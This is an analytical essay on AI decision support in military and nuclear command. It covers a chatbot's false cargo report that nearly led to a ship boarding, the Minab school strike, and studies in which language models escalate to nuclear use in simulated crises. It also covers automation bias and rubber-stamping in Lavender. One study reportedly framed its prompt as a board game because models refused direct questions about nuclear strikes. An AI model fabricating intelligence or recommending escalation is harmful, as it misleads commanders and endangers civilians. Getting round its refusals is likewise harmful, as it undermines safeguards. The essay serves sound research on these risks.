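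Commanders treated an analyst's report about a Chinese ship's cargo as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper into the report", according to a passage from CNN's story reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they called off the boarding.

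The officials learned only by investigating that AI had helped produce the report, so the commanders who ordered the preparations presumably hadn't known. This is very close to what the argument predicts. The claim reached the commanders without its source or any doubt the analyst may have had. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because an analyst who pasted in the chatbot's raw answer would at least have shown readers where it came from.

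The case involved military commanders and, as far as anyone has reported, no head of state, which is an important difference from the argument. The public record doesn't show who approved the boarding, which chatbot the analyst used or what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

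People did catch the error, which counts in favor of current practice, but they caught it very late, and nobody has explained what made them look again. It may have been a reliable check, if officials always examine the underlying intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, or it may have been luck, if somebody just happened to be suspicious. Officials also had time to reconsider while aircraft and boarding teams got into position, and a missile warning might not allow that. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Nobody can estimate how often such errors go undetected, because undetected errors don't get reported.

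Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers more cautiously to a "potential AI-hallucination", a false statement that an AI system made up. The senators want standards strong enough to keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence product, especially any that could lead to action against a nuclear-armed country.

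### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, and the military's target database still listed it as one.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement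 is years late.

In the same operation, the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude model, to suggest about 1,000 targets on the first day. It isn't public whether the school was one of them.

People with knowledge of the case disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans rather than AI. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The summary's headline goes further than these findings, in which AI is one of several causes.

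*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays American reporting, gives the clearest description of what "too much reliance" meant. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

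The two explanations could therefore both be true. People made the original mistake by failing to update the database, and a commander who used no AI could have struck the same building. But AI may have made the mistake harder to catch if officers took the absence of a flag to mean that the entry was sound, which would be an error of omission.

The Minab case supports the premise that doubts get lost on their way up the chain of command, but it is weak evidence that AI causes the loss. The analyst's doubt had been in the wrong database for about seven years, and recovering it did not require AI. American targeting doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon project that Maven grew out of, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse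 for failing to verify its intelligence.

Some targeting experts think more automation would help, for example by comparing each entry with public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have saved the school, since commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. But officers would need to see whether the software had made the comparison. On many displays, a target that the software had checked and found acceptable would look the same as one it had never checked, and the same could be true of a missile track.

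### What language models advise in simulated nuclear crises

At sea and in Minab, the problem was false or outdated information. AI can also influence a briefing by recommending what to do, and several researchers have tested what language models choose in hypothetical nuclear crises.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act.

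| Share of games in which the model reached at least this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 games per model if a model's match against itself counts twice, in which case one game changes a percentage by about seven points. Gemini started its full-scale war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars resulted from simulated accidents, although in one of them it had already chosen an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes.

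Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games. AI Frontiers describes this as models reaching "for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but signalling includes alerts and displays in which nobody fires a weapon. The figures for tactical nuclear use are more alarming. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline, but in 17% of games without one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The result still matters for nuclear warning because decisions there always have a deadline.

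*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) asked models to recommend a decision instead of playing a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by varying which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each question five times. Four were from Chinese developers, and the others were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, whose makers have all since released newer models.

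The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make them seem more normal.

In a briefing, inconsistent answers may be a bigger problem than the average answer. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 42%. A staff officer who asks only once can't tell whether asking again would produce a different answer. Asking five times and reporting any disagreement would be more honest, although a consistent answer can still be wrong. Gemini was the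 most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' answers also varied widely by country. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But American staff who used such a model to play the adversary in a war game would face a North Korea about three times as likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons as their own side, and might treat that impression as evidence in a briefing.

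The options offered also limited the models' answers. When the researchers reran some questions with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers. They typically proposed combinations or conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A short list of separate options, in a test or in a president's briefing, leaves out such responses.

Another August study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), found that a model's advice can depend on the language it reasons in. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a game for control of a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. By design, the prompt left out civilians and morality, and it presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear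 strike.

When Alpha was already winning easily and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. When the two sides were evenly matched, Sonnet's rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models in this study are no longer those companies' latest.

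Touchent then told Sonnet which language to use for its analysis. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it had to reason in English and 37% when it had to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned moral costs, although the prompt did not. This may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, but nobody can check this without access to the training data.

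Without any instruction about language, Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs in the same situation. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. This increase deserves as much attention as the effect of Japanese. A staff officer might add this instruction simply to get a more thorough answer, and nobody further up would think of it as a policy choice.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, and launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game. These rates are not comparable, because a model has many chances to escalate in a game but only one when answering a single question. Still, they are a good reason not to describe any model as hawkish or restrained without specifying its task.

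Elbaum and Panter are more optimistic about this sensitivity to wording, because wording can also make a model less aggressive. They repeated an earlier war game in which one model played eight countries over 14 days, and scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the average score by 48%. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions, which had already been rare, with about six across ten simulations.

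Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model, Mistral-7B, which was already far behind the leading systems in 2025. They chose it as a hard test because its makers had done less to prevent harmful answers, but a larger model might respond differently to the same instructions. A lower escalation score also doesn't always mean better advice. A model that recommended calm whatever the evidence would be as uninformative as an officer who rejects every alarm. If fewer than fifty extra words can more than halve the escalation, whoever writes those words has considerable influence over advice that a leader may think is neutral.

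### Playing a leader and advising one

In simulations like Payne's, a model plays the leader and its output is the decision. These simulations probably exaggerate the danger of a machine's bad recommendation, because when a model only advises a leader, a person can refuse the recommendation, ask for its sources or call the other side. In an earlier American-Chinese war game that Jensen and colleagues cite, models could also be more aggressive than national security experts, which suggests that human advisers would sometimes overrule them.

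The simulations also don't test whether a model would give leaders false information. In all of them, the researchers or the simulation supplied the facts, and the model only had to choose a response. An AI system that helps prepare real briefings also affects what the leader believes is happening. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot isn't known to have recommended anything, but it gave a false account of the cargo, and officers then responded as they normally would to a ship carrying nuclear components. A model could cause this kind of mistake even if it passed every test of restraint.

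Jensen and colleagues leave the effect of such models on human decisions to future research. Tao's experiment with the simulated North Korean crises is the closest existing test, because its participants received advice they believed came from a language model. But they knew where the advice came from and could read the underlying indicators themselves, whereas the leader in the argument about briefings may not know the source or be able to read the indicators.

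No published experiment appears to have tested that situation, though one wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give experienced officers the same crisis file in full, in a summary by a human analyst or in a summary by an AI, without saying who or what had written the summary. The file would contain one report that cast doubt on the main conclusion. The researchers could then measure how often each kind of summary left that report out, and how much its absence changed the officers' decisions. The comparison would need the human summaries because staff officers leave things out too.

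## Whether decision support makes leaders act faster

In March 2025 General Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", in testimony that Shanahan quotes. Faster analysis could give a president more time to think before the same deadline, or it could lead to an earlier decision.

Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI can recognise patterns in warning data faster than a person can, which could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that extra minutes could allow deliberate reasoning instead of snap judgement. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, however, AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation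 thinks AI could shorten decision times if states rush to automate their responses, but wants them to use it to give leaders more time.

### An illustrative time budget

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and a state wants to be able to launch before it lands. Assessment takes 8 minutes, briefing the leader takes 5, and sending the order takes another 5. That leaves 12 minutes for the decision. If software cuts the assessment to 3 minutes, the leader has 17. These numbers are illustrative, and real steps may overlap.

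| Minutes left for the decision | Assessment takes 8 minutes | Software cuts it to 3 | Software cuts it to 3, then people check the result for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute flight | 12 | 17 | 12 |
| 15-minute flight | None (3 too few) | 2 | None (3 too few) |

The last column illustrates the warning from Amoroso and colleagues that checking the software's answer could use up the time it saved.

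For a 15-minute flight, typical of a missile from a nearby submarine, faster analysis could make launch on warning possible where it had been impossible. With the slower assessment, the leader can't launch before impact, so the state has to plan to retaliate afterwards. With the software, the leader has two minutes to decide. This is arguably worse than having no time, because a military might build a plan around those two minutes even though nobody could make a sensible decision in them.

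In the 30-minute case, the software's benefit depends on when everyone expects the leader to answer. The order has to go out by minute 25. The briefing ends at minute 13 with the slower assessment and at minute 8 with the software. If the leader then thinks for five minutes, the decision comes at minute 18 without the software and at minute 13 with it. If radar can first detect the warheads at minute 15, roughly what Forden and colleagues estimated for Soviet radars in 1983, only the leader with the slower assessment would have the radar evidence when deciding.

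In the earlier worked example, an alarm from one system meant a 9% chance of attack. A second, independent sensor of the same quality would raise that to 99.9% if it also detected missiles and lower it to 0.1% if it didn't. Software can't make the radar evidence arrive sooner, so a three-minute assessment of a launch from deep inside a continent would rely on satellites alone.

Decision support is dangerous in this way only if it shortens assessment, institutions use the saved time to act sooner, and acting sooner on an ambiguous warning makes mistakes more likely.

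### How much time the software saves

Most public evidence about speed comes from the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that the American military used in Iran. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven saves time by putting drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map, and by ranking the aircraft or other weapons that could strike a chosen target. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An anonymous official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed, and language models with a further fivefold increase.

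Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the Iran war Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They also write that an Army corps had earlier used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. That figure looks like a mistake, because the assessment that CSIS quotes compares staff numbers rather than speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That reduction in staff is impressive, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice an error.

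AI would probably save less time in missile warning than in work where people spend most of their time collecting data, because sensor data already reaches warning crews automatically. Blair estimates that a crew gives its first assessment in about three minutes, and much of the remaining delay comes from waiting for radar and getting the president on the line. The Pentagon also has other priorities for AI. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

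Officers may also distrust the software. Horowitz expects an early period of overconfidence in military AI, followed by a "trust gap" in which people trust it less than its performance deserves. If officers distrusted the software enough to repeat the whole assessment by hand, it would save no time. Decision support has been shown to shorten planning and intelligence work, but there is no comparable public evidence about nuclear warning.

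### What institutions do with the saved time

Israel's reported use of AI targeting in Gaza is the clearest case of an institution using the time it saved to take more action. Amoroso and colleagues cite press interviews in which anonymous sources said that the targeting division went from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. The pressure came from commanders, who expected people to keep pace with the software, rather than from a deadline set by an incoming missile.

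In its opening days, the American and Israeli campaign in Iran hit more targets a day than any other campaign in recent decades, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Breaking Defense, said American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. It's hard to tell how much Maven contributed to this speed. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the 1,000 targets struck on the first day came from a list Central Command had kept for years. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day, because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest and staff had to identify and validate new targets.

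Unlike a targeting office, a president isn't rewarded for making more decisions, and a state whose nuclear forces can survive an attack doesn't have to decide before the missiles land. Horowitz thinks a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate after an attack, or second-strike capability, will largely determine how it uses AI. A government that is sure its submarines would survive has little reason to accept unreliable software in return for speed. It could use the extra five minutes to think, or wait until after the attack to decide. Governments have much more reason to automate and launch early if they fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to do so than the United States.

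This is the best objection to the argument from speed, and it implies that the same software could slow decisions in one country and speed them up in another. But the objection applies to a state only as long as its leaders believe their forces would survive an attack. AI could weaken that belief by helping an enemy track mobile missile launchers on land or submarines passing through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would make a disarming strike practical. Launchers could move before the weapons arrived, and small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. A government might still worry about being tracked, which could make it less willing to wait even if the tracking didn't work.

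Survivable forces, such as submarines safely at sea, also do less to prevent smaller steps like raising the alert level or sending ships towards the crisis. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, points out that leaders often need less confidence to respond to an event than to interpret it. Its example is China's military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, which could have been political signalling, coercion or preparation for war. Faster warning could prompt leaders to take a visible precaution before anyone has worked out the purpose of such exercises.

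During a false alarm in June 1980, American bomber crews went to their aircraft under a standing rule that didn't depend on AI. If a government kept such a rule and gave its crews faster software, they would start taking precautions sooner without benefiting the leader.

### Fear of a faster opponent

Military planners want AI partly because they expect their opponents to have it. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, talked about operating at "machine speed", so that one side could act before the other had finished deciding. Horowitz describes how this speed could affect nuclear policy. A country that expected to lose a conventional war very quickly might fear that its leaders would have no time for a reasoned nuclear decision. It might then adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

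Once a missile is in the air, its flight time sets the deadline, regardless of how fast the opponent's software is. Fear of a faster opponent is therefore more likely to cut deliberation short earlier in a crisis, when there is no fixed deadline and each side can imagine that the other is about to act. If both sides buy software to get ahead, each may finish its assessments sooner and still feel it has less time than before.

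Horowitz also gives a reason for doubt, noting that nuclear war plans already cover conventional wars that go badly, so a quicker defeat need not change them. This is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites and networks, because a conventional attack on those systems could look like the start of a nuclear one.

### Attachment to the first option

A leader can also waste extra time by settling on an answer at the start. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency doctors, reviews experiments on how people use AI advice under time pressure. In one, people who received a recommendation at the start were less likely to depart from it when they were short of time. In another, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice were more likely to change their answers when they had longer to decide. People under time pressure seem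 to keep the first answer they have, whether it came from the AI or from themselves.

If the same is true of leaders, whether they hear a recommendation before or after forming their own view may matter as much as how long they have to decide. A president who hears a recommendation at minute 8 and settles on it at minute 9 gains nothing from having until minute 25. A president who first forms a view from the evidence might resist a bad recommendation, but could also cling to a mistaken first impression.

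The options leaders are given also matter. In late 2021, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt ran a virtual-reality nuclear crisis with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals. In the scenario, a president has 15 minutes to respond, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt says the great majority of participants chose one of the three options they were given. Most chose an escalatory one, and very few decided not to respond. Weiner says participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway.

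The simulation concerned deadlines and menus of options, not AI advice. But decision-support software could well produce the menu, and changing the options on it might affect the decision more than a few extra minutes would. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people in experiments choose not to launch when that is a listed option, while most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't.

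### Weapons detected late

Some newer weapons could take away the time that software might save. A boost-glide weapon, such as Russia's Avangard, rides a rocket to high speed and then glides and manoeuvres towards its target. AI Frontiers points out that these weapons aren't much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they can fly around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. It estimates that this cuts the decision window from roughly 15 to 30 minutes to under 10.

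That estimate probably applies better to radar than to satellites, which should still detect the heat of the rocket at launch. But early detection by satellite would be less useful than usual, because the weapon can turn, so its first few minutes of flight don't reveal where it will land.

Suppose, for illustration, that radar detects a glider 8 minutes before impact in a 30-minute flight. Because the launch order has to go out 5 minutes before impact, the leader would have 3 minutes to use the radar evidence. Cutting the satellite assessment from 8 minutes to 3 would not extend those 3 minutes, because all the time saved comes before radar detects the glider. A government determined to launch before impact would be under pressure to stop waiting for radar, and software that gave a confident answer from satellite data alone might make that seem reasonable.

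The time budget gives the leader 17 minutes in this case too, so a planner who looked only at the total might think AI had solved the problem.

### Whether acting sooner causes more mistakes

Quick decisions aren't always worse, especially when people have good advice. In one experiment, 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's help. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports that the AI significantly improved their accuracy, while time pressure made no significant difference to it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reviews another experiment, in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when the AI's recommendation came first.

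Time pressure did make the pathologists follow the AI's advice more closely. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), the average score for how closely their final estimates followed the AI's rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. Whether this improves accuracy depends on whether the AI is right. In 67 of 560 estimates, the AI's advice moved the pathologists across a 25% threshold; they corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of time pressure on accuracy.

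Acting quickly could reduce accuracy more in missile warning than in these experiments. A warning officer who waits may receive new evidence from a different sensor, while a pathologist has the whole tissue image from the start and gains only more time to examine it.

Better software could make an early decision less risky by producing fewer false alarms, but it would have to make up for the evidence the leader no longer waits for. In the time budget, the leader with the software decides at minute 13, before the radar evidence arrives. The software would have to cut false alarms by a factor of about 9,900 for a satellite alarm alone to justify as much confidence as one confirmed by radar. That assumes the radar is as good as the satellite system and independent of it. If radar confirmation were only as informative as the human officer's approval in the earlier example, a 19-fold cut would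 be enough.

A leader who receives an early assessment can also wait for the radar data before acting. Acting sooner raises the risk of error only when useful evidence is still to come, so it matters a great deal whether the leader knows what that evidence is.

### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

The best-known test of whether machine speed leads to escalation is a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against a regionally dominant China, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and used these settings to signal resolve.

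The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), study leader Yuna Wong recalls that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other, without anyone caring much. But the fighting in the game killed people, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The study also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

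The game shows how speed could cause escalation, but not how likely this is. It was a single exploratory exercise, so it can't show whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons. It also concerned a conventional conflict in which machines could act by themselves, whereas decision support leaves the action to a person, who can stop to think. The wargame is relevant to decision support mainly when that person approves whatever the software proposes, because the machine then sets the pace, as it did in the game.

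CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says that writers on AI and deterrence commonly worry about "flash wars", in which fighting escalates too fast for people to control. There is still little evidence on the simpler question of whether having unmanned weapons makes leaders more willing to use force, and RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) calls their effect unclear.

### Whether conventional targeting is a fair guide

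Maven's record in Iran is weak evidence of how decision support would affect the speed of a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Much of the work it speeds up is finding targets and matching them to weapons, which nuclear planners largely do before a crisis begins. Its reported pace is also for strikes carried out after a political decision to go to war, and there is no public evidence that Maven sped up that decision.

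The first day of the campaign is the closest parallel, because American forces were working through an existing target list. It suggests that software can help a military carry out a prepared plan very quickly once a leader has approved it. In a nuclear war, such software would shorten the time needed to send and execute orders, which could give the leader longer to decide, provided nobody moved the decision earlier.

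Conventional targeting is a better guide to the war that might precede nuclear use. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites the Washington Post's sources as saying that Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations". A leader losing a war at that pace could have less time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even if the warning time for a nuclear attack were unchanged.

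The hunt for Iran's missiles is also relevant to whether nuclear forces can survive. Planners can't know in advance where a mobile launcher will be, so finding one resembles the work Maven does well. AI Frontiers describes Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles before American drones found and destroyed them. According to CSIS, Israel's military said that 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by the sixteenth day of the war.

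A nuclear state with 50 mobile launchers would still have 15 after losing 70% of them, and it would have had sixteen days to use them. An attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would need to destroy nearly all the launchers almost at once, and nothing in Iran came close to that. But a government that relies on a few mobile launchers might still decide that waiting was too risky.

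## How confirming can become normal practice

A short deadline can lead people to confirm an AI's recommendations instead of assessing them, but so can years of unhurried routine work. Sociologists call this normalisation, in which people inside an organisation come to treat as ordinary what outsiders would see as a danger sign. The idea comes from Diane Vaughan, who spent about nine years studying why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

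### Challenger and the rules NASA followed

Engineers knew there were problems with the O-rings, the rubber seals meant to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the engineers added heat-resistant putty as a further seal. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In the hours before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned against flying below 53°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff, a seal failed, and all seven people aboard died.

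Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had broken safety rules. In *Risk in the rules*, an interview by Davies (1996), she recalls discovering that the supposed violations were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". After each flight, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. They then judged whether the joint was safe enough to fly again, and each safe return made the next approval easier.

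Vaughan found that unsafe practices can become normal even when people follow the rules. This fits nuclear command better than the common use of "normalisation" to mean that rule-breaking has become routine. If the rule is that an officer must review and approve each conclusion, an officer who glances at the screen and approves has arguably obeyed it, and an inspector who compared the log with the rule would find nothing wrong.

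Researchers have described similar drift in hospitals. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* notes that poor practice tends to become normal when no harm follows. *Why digital health fails silently* adds that informal habits can replace formal safeguards without the organisation noticing. Missile warning is an extreme case because a crew could go a whole career without the one event that would expose a bad habit.

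### How the habit could form

A hypothetical warning centre reviews 100 machine conclusions a day and spends ten minutes on each. At first the software makes frequent mistakes, so officers often disagree with it and everyone can see why they check. Engineers improve it until it makes one mistake in 10,000 conclusions. The officers then find a mistake about every 100 days, after about 1,700 hours of checking. If the error rate falls to one in 100,000, they find one about every 1,000 days, after nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of one person's full-time work.

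Each mistake may be as dangerous as before, but checking now looks like a waste of money. A commander who needs staff elsewhere could halve the team and allow five minutes to check each conclusion instead of ten. The machine would have a 69% chance of making no mistakes in the following year, so the cut would probably seem harmless. The commander could then reasonably cut further, and move training hours from reading sensor data to operating the software.

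Officers would then lose skill, because experienced ones would get little practice at finding the machine's mistakes and recruits might never have found one. If they misread the data in one case in 100, while the machine was wrong in one in 100,000, only about one override in a thousand would correct the machine. The rest would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A supervisor would have good reason to discourage overrides, and following the machine would be the sensible policy for a crew with so little skill. Giving the crew more time would no longer help much, because its members would only be able to confirm what the machine recommended.

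No military has to take any of these steps, but each could look sensible to the person taking it. The early steps would be much easier to reverse than the later ones. A commander needs only a day to restore ten minutes per check, while training a new generation of officers to read the sensors could take years.

### Blame and missing feedback

Officers may also go along with a machine they doubt because, as Amoroso and colleagues pointed out, they risk less blame by following it than by overriding it. Call the expected blame for overriding a machine that was right *O*, and the blame for following one that was wrong *F*. An officer who cared only about avoiding blame would override when

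chance that the machine is wrong > *O* ÷ (*O* + *F*)

If an officer would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the machine and for wrongly confirming its alarm, the officer overrides whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding brings four times as much blame, the officer needs to be 80% sure that the machine is wrong before overriding it, and if it brings twenty times as much, 95% sure. In the earlier worked example, 91% of the machine's alarms were false, so an officer facing twenty times as much blame for wrongly overriding would pass an alarm up the chain while believing it was probably false.

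Fear of blame can also make officers more sceptical of alarms. An officer might be criticised for approving an alert that sent bomber crews running to their aircraft for nothing. Whether this pressure is stronger than the pressure to confirm depends on the service and its rules, and there are no public data comparing the two.

Crews have no real attacks to learn from, so their experience is one-sided. When the machine reports an attack and no missile lands, they learn that it raises false alarms. They can't learn whether it would miss an attack or whether they would recognise one themselves. Any officer who ever insisted that a track the machine had dismissed was a nuclear attack would have been wrong, so crews would learn from experience not to override the machine in that way.

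On most days, a crew would confirm a conclusion of "no threat". It is unclear whether a habit of approving harmless conclusions would carry over to the first conclusion of "attack". An alarm is unusual enough to make people examine the data. But a run of accurate assessments did not make participants in Tao's simulated crises any warier of a bad one.

### Evidence for the separate steps

No published study has followed a warning crew for years to see whether confirming becomes normal practice, so the evidence covers only separate parts of the process. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review that linked consistently accurate automation to more automation bias, which supports the idea that people check a reliable machine less. But that finding comes from research on automation in general, and Romeo and Conti (2025) write in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that studies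 of the bias in modern AI-driven workplaces remain limited.

Training may offer some protection. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but the experiment tested them only once, with an unfamiliar adviser, and not after years of using a tool that had rarely failed. Kahn and colleagues conclude from airline cockpits that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. From comparing the Patriot and Aegis weapon systems, they also conclude that a military's doctrine, training and certification can produce this bias. The Army's rote drills for Patriot crews are an example, though they taught crews to trust the system from the start instead of letting their judgement fade through disuse.

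The evidence on loss of skill is weaker. People probably get worse at a task they stop doing. In the aircraft-recognition experiment, less skilled participants changed their answers more often after receiving advice, but the experiment compared people at a single point in time, so it didn't show whether skill declines when a machine takes over the work.

Crew members can also stop checking one another through groupthink, the tendency of a close group to settle on a shared view and stop questioning it. This can happen without AI. Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war, for example, criticised the government's flawed intelligence and its failure to challenge assumptions. A computer's conclusion could make groupthink more likely by giving everyone the same starting point, so that the first officer to object has to disagree with both the computer and their colleagues.

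### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known report of people confirming a machine's conclusions on a large scale concerns Lavender, the Israeli targeting program. The original report, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. The army let officers adopt the program's lists without examining its reasons or the raw intelligence behind them. The officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target, just to check the target's sex, said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officers knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

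According to Fortune (2024), the officers explained that the list was very long and most people on it were of low importance. One person working full time could check 37,000 names in about five weeks at 20 seconds each, but would need about six years at 20 minutes each. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and a check of the target's sex would have caught only the women among them.

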